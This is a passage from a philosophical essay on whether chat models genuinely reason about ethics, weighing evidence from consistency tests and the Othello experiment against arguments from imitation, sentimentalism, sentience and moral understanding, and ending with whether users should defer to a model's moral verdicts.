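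Lazar claims that today's systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". He invites doubters to put any moral problem to one of the best models with reasoning turned on, and predicts that it will give a more sophisticated and sensible answer than most people would. But this tests performance, and an impressed reader can't tell from the answer whether the model responded to the moral reasons or reproduced what thoughtful people have written about them.

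Experiments that change the case are stronger evidence. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes checking whether a model identifies the same moral features after morally irrelevant changes. Lazar describes such a test, in which his group added irrelevant detail, an unrelated surrounding chat, or deliberate distractions to 1,000 generated cases. The models still identified largely the same features, except for one very small model. This is more encouraging than the earlier finding by Kilov and colleagues that several models did worse than lay people when irrelevant facts surrounded the relevant ones.

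A model could list the right considerations each time it is given a case and still reach different judgements, because it weighs them differently. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A model could also miss the same consideration every time, which a test of stability would not detect.

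The claim about the median person is therefore plausible for analytical competence on written cases, where models have matched or beaten lay people in several comparisons. There is much less evidence for it when it comes to practical competence or coherent judgements across many cases. Lazar largely agrees. He thinks models reason well about single cases but calls coherence across cases the frontier, and he makes no definite claim about moral reasoning from video.

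Lazar also considers the objection that this sets a higher bar for AI than for people, who are rarely coherent. One of Moore and Gottlieb's students asked whether humans could prove their own competence by the standard applied to models. Lazar replies that courts, colleagues and social pressure restrain inconsistent people, and that human limits are no reason to expect little of AI. This is a good reason to demand more of a model before trusting it with important decisions, but inconsistency doesn't show that a model doesn't reason at all, since most people are inconsistent too.

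### The argument from imitation

The most common sceptical argument starts from how chat models work. IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* quotes Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford, who says that "what we are seeing is not moral reasoning" but prediction of the most plausible continuation of a prompt. Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, a law professor in Toronto, likewise attributes the appearance of moral reasoning to statistical patterns that models pick up from human text. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

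1. A chat model produces its replies by predicting plausible text from patterns in human writing.
2. A system that produces replies in this way imitates reasoning and does not reason.
3. Therefore, a chat model's moral replies are imitation and not reasoning.

The premise is roughly true, although post-training also rewards replies for qualities other than plausibility. But knowing how developers trained a model isn't enough to tell what it learned, because a network may find many ways to predict text. Working out who committed the crime, for instance, helps predict the last line of a detective story.

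A network trained only to predict can still learn something about its subject, as an experiment with the board game Othello shows. In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its internal activity represented the state of the board, and that when they altered this representation, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The experiment doesn't show that chat models represent wrongness in a comparable way, but it does show that being trained to predict can't settle whether what they do counts as ethical reasoning.

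The argument might also rule out ethical reasoning in people. Children learn moral language largely by copying adults, and many adults repeat opinions they have never examined. We still usually accept that some people reason, because they go on to apply what they copied to situations their parents never mentioned.

A more careful sceptic can drop the claim that prediction rules out reasoning and argue only that imitation would explain the evidence just as well. If a model would write a fluent moral argument whether or not it reasoned, its fluency is not evidence of reasoning. The Othello experiment doesn't refute this argument, which is essentially the facsimile problem.

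Kierans and colleagues, in a *Position* paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning, distinguish between two tasks. One is to predict the distribution of judgements a population would give on a moral question. The other is to derive a judgement from the principles of a moral theory and the relevant features of the case, and to justify it with a valid derivation. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other. A model could predict that 60% of people would call an act wrong without being able to derive its wrongness from any principles. A model that reasoned flawlessly as a utilitarian would often disagree with the public.

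Evidence can help distinguish imitation from reasoning. A model that imitates should do worse on cases unlike those in its training text. When familiar wording and moral substance point to different verdicts, it should follow the wording, whereas a model that reasons should follow the substance. The results so far are mixed. Models identify moral features consistently, which favours reasoning, but the 99-point shifts between paraphrases suggest sensitivity to wording. A single model may well reason in some cases and match patterns in others, as people do.

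Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist whom IBM Think also interviewed, holds instead that genuine moral reasoning requires ethical theories, codes and relevant laws in a formal representation that a system can reason over. He says he isn't aware of anyone precisely formalising even traffic laws. A formal representation would make a system's reasoning easier to check, but requiring one is too strict as a definition, since people reasoned about promises and theft long before anyone invented formal logic.

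### Whether moral judgement needs feeling

Sentimentalists, who include David Hume and Adam Smith, hold that morality depends on feelings such as sympathy, approval and resentment. Hume wrote that reason alone would not stop him from preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, and a Stanford course on moral agency still introduces the view with a version of this example. Applied to chat models, the argument is:

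1. Judging an act to be wrong consists at least partly in feeling disapproval of it, or in being disposed to feel it.
2. Chat models have no feelings.
3. Therefore, chat models do not make moral judgements.

A sentimentalist can admit that models often say the right thing. A woman who has never seen colour can learn that ripe tomatoes and stop signs are red, and can answer most questions about the colours of things. But she depends on people who see, and couldn't say what colour a newly discovered flower was until someone described it. On this view, a model's knowledge of right and wrong is second-hand in the same way, because it learned what people disapprove of from a record of their disapproval.

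The view that moral judgement requires feeling faces difficulties. Kant described a man whose own sorrows have extinguished all his sympathy, but who still helps others because he sees that he ought to. Psychopathy, which involves reduced empathy and guilt, allows the view to be tested on real people. In a 2012 study, Aharoni and two colleagues found that prisoners with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral wrongs from acts that are wrong only by convention about as well as other prisoners did. A sentimentalist can reply that these prisoners' feelings were weakened rather than absent, or that they too had learned second-hand what other people condemn.

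That reply shows how the argument can become impossible to test. If sentimentalism is the psychological claim that nothing without feelings can judge reliably, then a model that judged new cases well would be evidence against it. But if feeling is part of what "moral judgement" means, no performance could refute it, and the dispute is about whether to use the phrase for what models do. The woman deciding whether to report her friend might not care whether a good answer counts as moral judgement.

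Lazar suggests that moral competence in a system without sentience might be a counterexample to sentimentalism, but that it might count in the theory's favour if a model's moral judgements turned out to depend on internal circuits that function like emotions. Researchers could test for this dependence by suppressing those circuits and checking whether the model's moral judgements got worse while its other abilities stayed the same. Even then, something that functions like an emotion need not involve any experience.

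### Whether moral agents must be sentient

In *Moral Zombies*, a 2021 article, the philosopher Carissa Véliz makes experience itself the requirement. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature that behaves like a person but has no inner experience. Véliz argues that algorithms are in effect moral zombies, and that they can be neither autonomous nor accountable:

1. Acting for moral reasons requires valuing things and understanding what it means to hurt someone.
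2. Only a being that can feel is able to value anything, and only a being with experience of pain understands what it means to inflict it.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. Therefore, algorithms do not act for moral reasons and are not moral agents.

She thinks an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, each with a number for its importance. This fits much of what people find hollow in a chat model's sympathy, since the model has nothing at stake when it recommends keeping a painful promise.

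The claim about pain is the most doubtful. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can understand that it is wrong to break someone's leg. They have suffered in other ways, so their case weakens the claim but doesn't refute it. Still, knowing what pain is like seems different from knowing that it counts against an action. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can correctly judge that a patient with one should be treated before a patient with a mild rash.

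Whether models feel anything is in principle a factual question, but there is no accepted test for sentience. What a model writes about its feelings is poor evidence either way, because it learned from text by people who have feelings, and developers train it in how to talk about itself. So this premise may well be true, but current evidence can do little to confirm or refute it.

The conclusion is also narrow. Véliz is writing about moral agency, which includes being answerable for what one does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly says that current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Someone could accept both claims and still hold that a model can work out which considerations matter in a dilemma and what they support. Snoswell and colleagues take roughly this position. When they discuss what a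 model ought to do, they place any guilt or blame for failure on the user or developer.

The argument therefore matters most when a model acts rather than advises. If a model makes a bad decision about which patient gets a kidney, blaming it is pointless, so a person has to remain responsible.

### Whether models grasp why an act is wrong

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes moral knowledge from moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). One of her examples is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but hears from a trustworthy friend that it is wrong, and believes the friend without thinking about it further. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it or work out what it implies about leather shoes.

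Hills was writing about people, but a sceptic about chat models can adapt her view:

1. Reasoning morally requires understanding why acts are right or wrong.
2. Testimony can pass on the knowledge that an act is wrong but not the understanding of why.
3. Everything a chat model has learned about morality is testimony from the people who wrote its training text.
4. Therefore, chat models do not reason morally.

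Eleanor's friend gives her only a verdict, without the reasons for it. If he had also explained how farms treat animals and why their suffering matters, she might have come to understand the verdict, though she would have had to do some of the reasoning herself. A model's training text is full of explanations, objections and worked cases, and post-training gives it practice in applying them. People learn most of what they understand about ethics from similar materials and their own experience. So the fact that a model learned about ethics from text doesn't show that it understands nothing.

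Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities, which makes her account more useful for testing models than for ruling them out. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons differ slightly. Researchers can test all of these abilities without deciding whether a model feels anything.

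On this measure, models are the opposite of Eleanor. They explain their conclusions very well, but it is less certain that they draw them from the reasons they give. We could partly test this by changing the fact behind a model's stated reason and seeing whether its verdict changes. A fuller test would also introduce the same fact into an apparently unrelated case. A model that changed both verdicts accordingly, across many examples and wordings, would have most of what Hills means by understanding. Keeping its verdicts and finding new reasons would show only that it can write explanations.

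### Whether a user may defer to a model

Even if a model reasons well, a user may not be justified in adopting its verdict without seeing why it is right. People often defer to doctors and mechanics, but Hills gives a reason not to defer about right and wrong. A good person tries to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and someone who has only a friend's word to go on can't do that.

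David Enoch argues the opposite in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He says that if a friend judges more reliably than he does whether a war is justified, he ought to defer to the friend, because otherwise he accepts a greater risk of wronging other people just to think for himself. Suppose that a manager's decisions about whom to dismiss are fair 60% of the time and a model's would be fair 75% of the time. Over 100 decisions, 15 more people would be treated unfairly if the manager decided alone, and they might reasonably resent it.

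Enoch's argument is strong when a mistake would harm other people, but it depends on knowing that the adviser is more reliable. Sarah McGrath points out that this is unusually hard to establish in ethics. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but there is no independent record of moral truth to check an adviser's verdicts against. Users can only test a model on questions they already feel sure about and hope that its reliability carries over to harder ones.

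*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that chat models' answers count as ethical reasoning. The study compared models' and people's judgements of detailed real-life dilemmas and found that they matched when most people agreed. When people were divided, the models failed to capture the range of human judgements and drew on a narrower set of values. Prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap. A model that misses a range of views isn't necessarily wrong, since one side may be right. But checking its answers against common opinion tests it on dilemmas where most people agree, and those are the ones where users least need help.

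Reasonableness in Snoswell's sense doesn't justify deference either. Two reasonable advisers can give opposite advice, so a user who defers to one lets chance, or a developer, decide between them. Michael Hilton, a software engineering professor, told IBM Think that if models only reflect their training data, people who delegate moral decisions to them rely on some unidentified part of that data. Even if the models do reason, users still don't know which values a model started from.

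Some proposals for AI moral advisers try to avoid the problem. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu suggested in 2018 that an adviser should learn the user's own moral principles and apply them with better information and less bias than the user has. The user would defer to it about facts and consistency but not about basic values. This would suit a committed vegetarian choosing a medicine, but it would give less help to someone whose principles conflict. It would also apply a bigot's principles as readily as anyone else's. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020 that an AI adviser should instead question users, as Socrates did, so that they improve their own reasoning. This gives users reasons they can assess, though someone in an emergency may not have time for it.

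Either kind of adviser would have to notice what the user hasn't said, because a user who doesn't know which facts are relevant will probably leave some out. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information before judging.

Instead of deferring to the model or ignoring it, the woman can treat its verdict as a reason to think again. If she was about to report her friend and the model advises against it, she can look in its answer for a consideration she had missed and decide whether it is a good one. If it is, she can rely on that consideration rather than on the model's authority. When time is short and a mistake would harm someone else, deferring to an adviser with a good record may be the responsible choice. But here she has time, and she will have to answer to her friend. "A chatbot told me to" would give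 the friend no reason to accept what she did and no argument to dispute.
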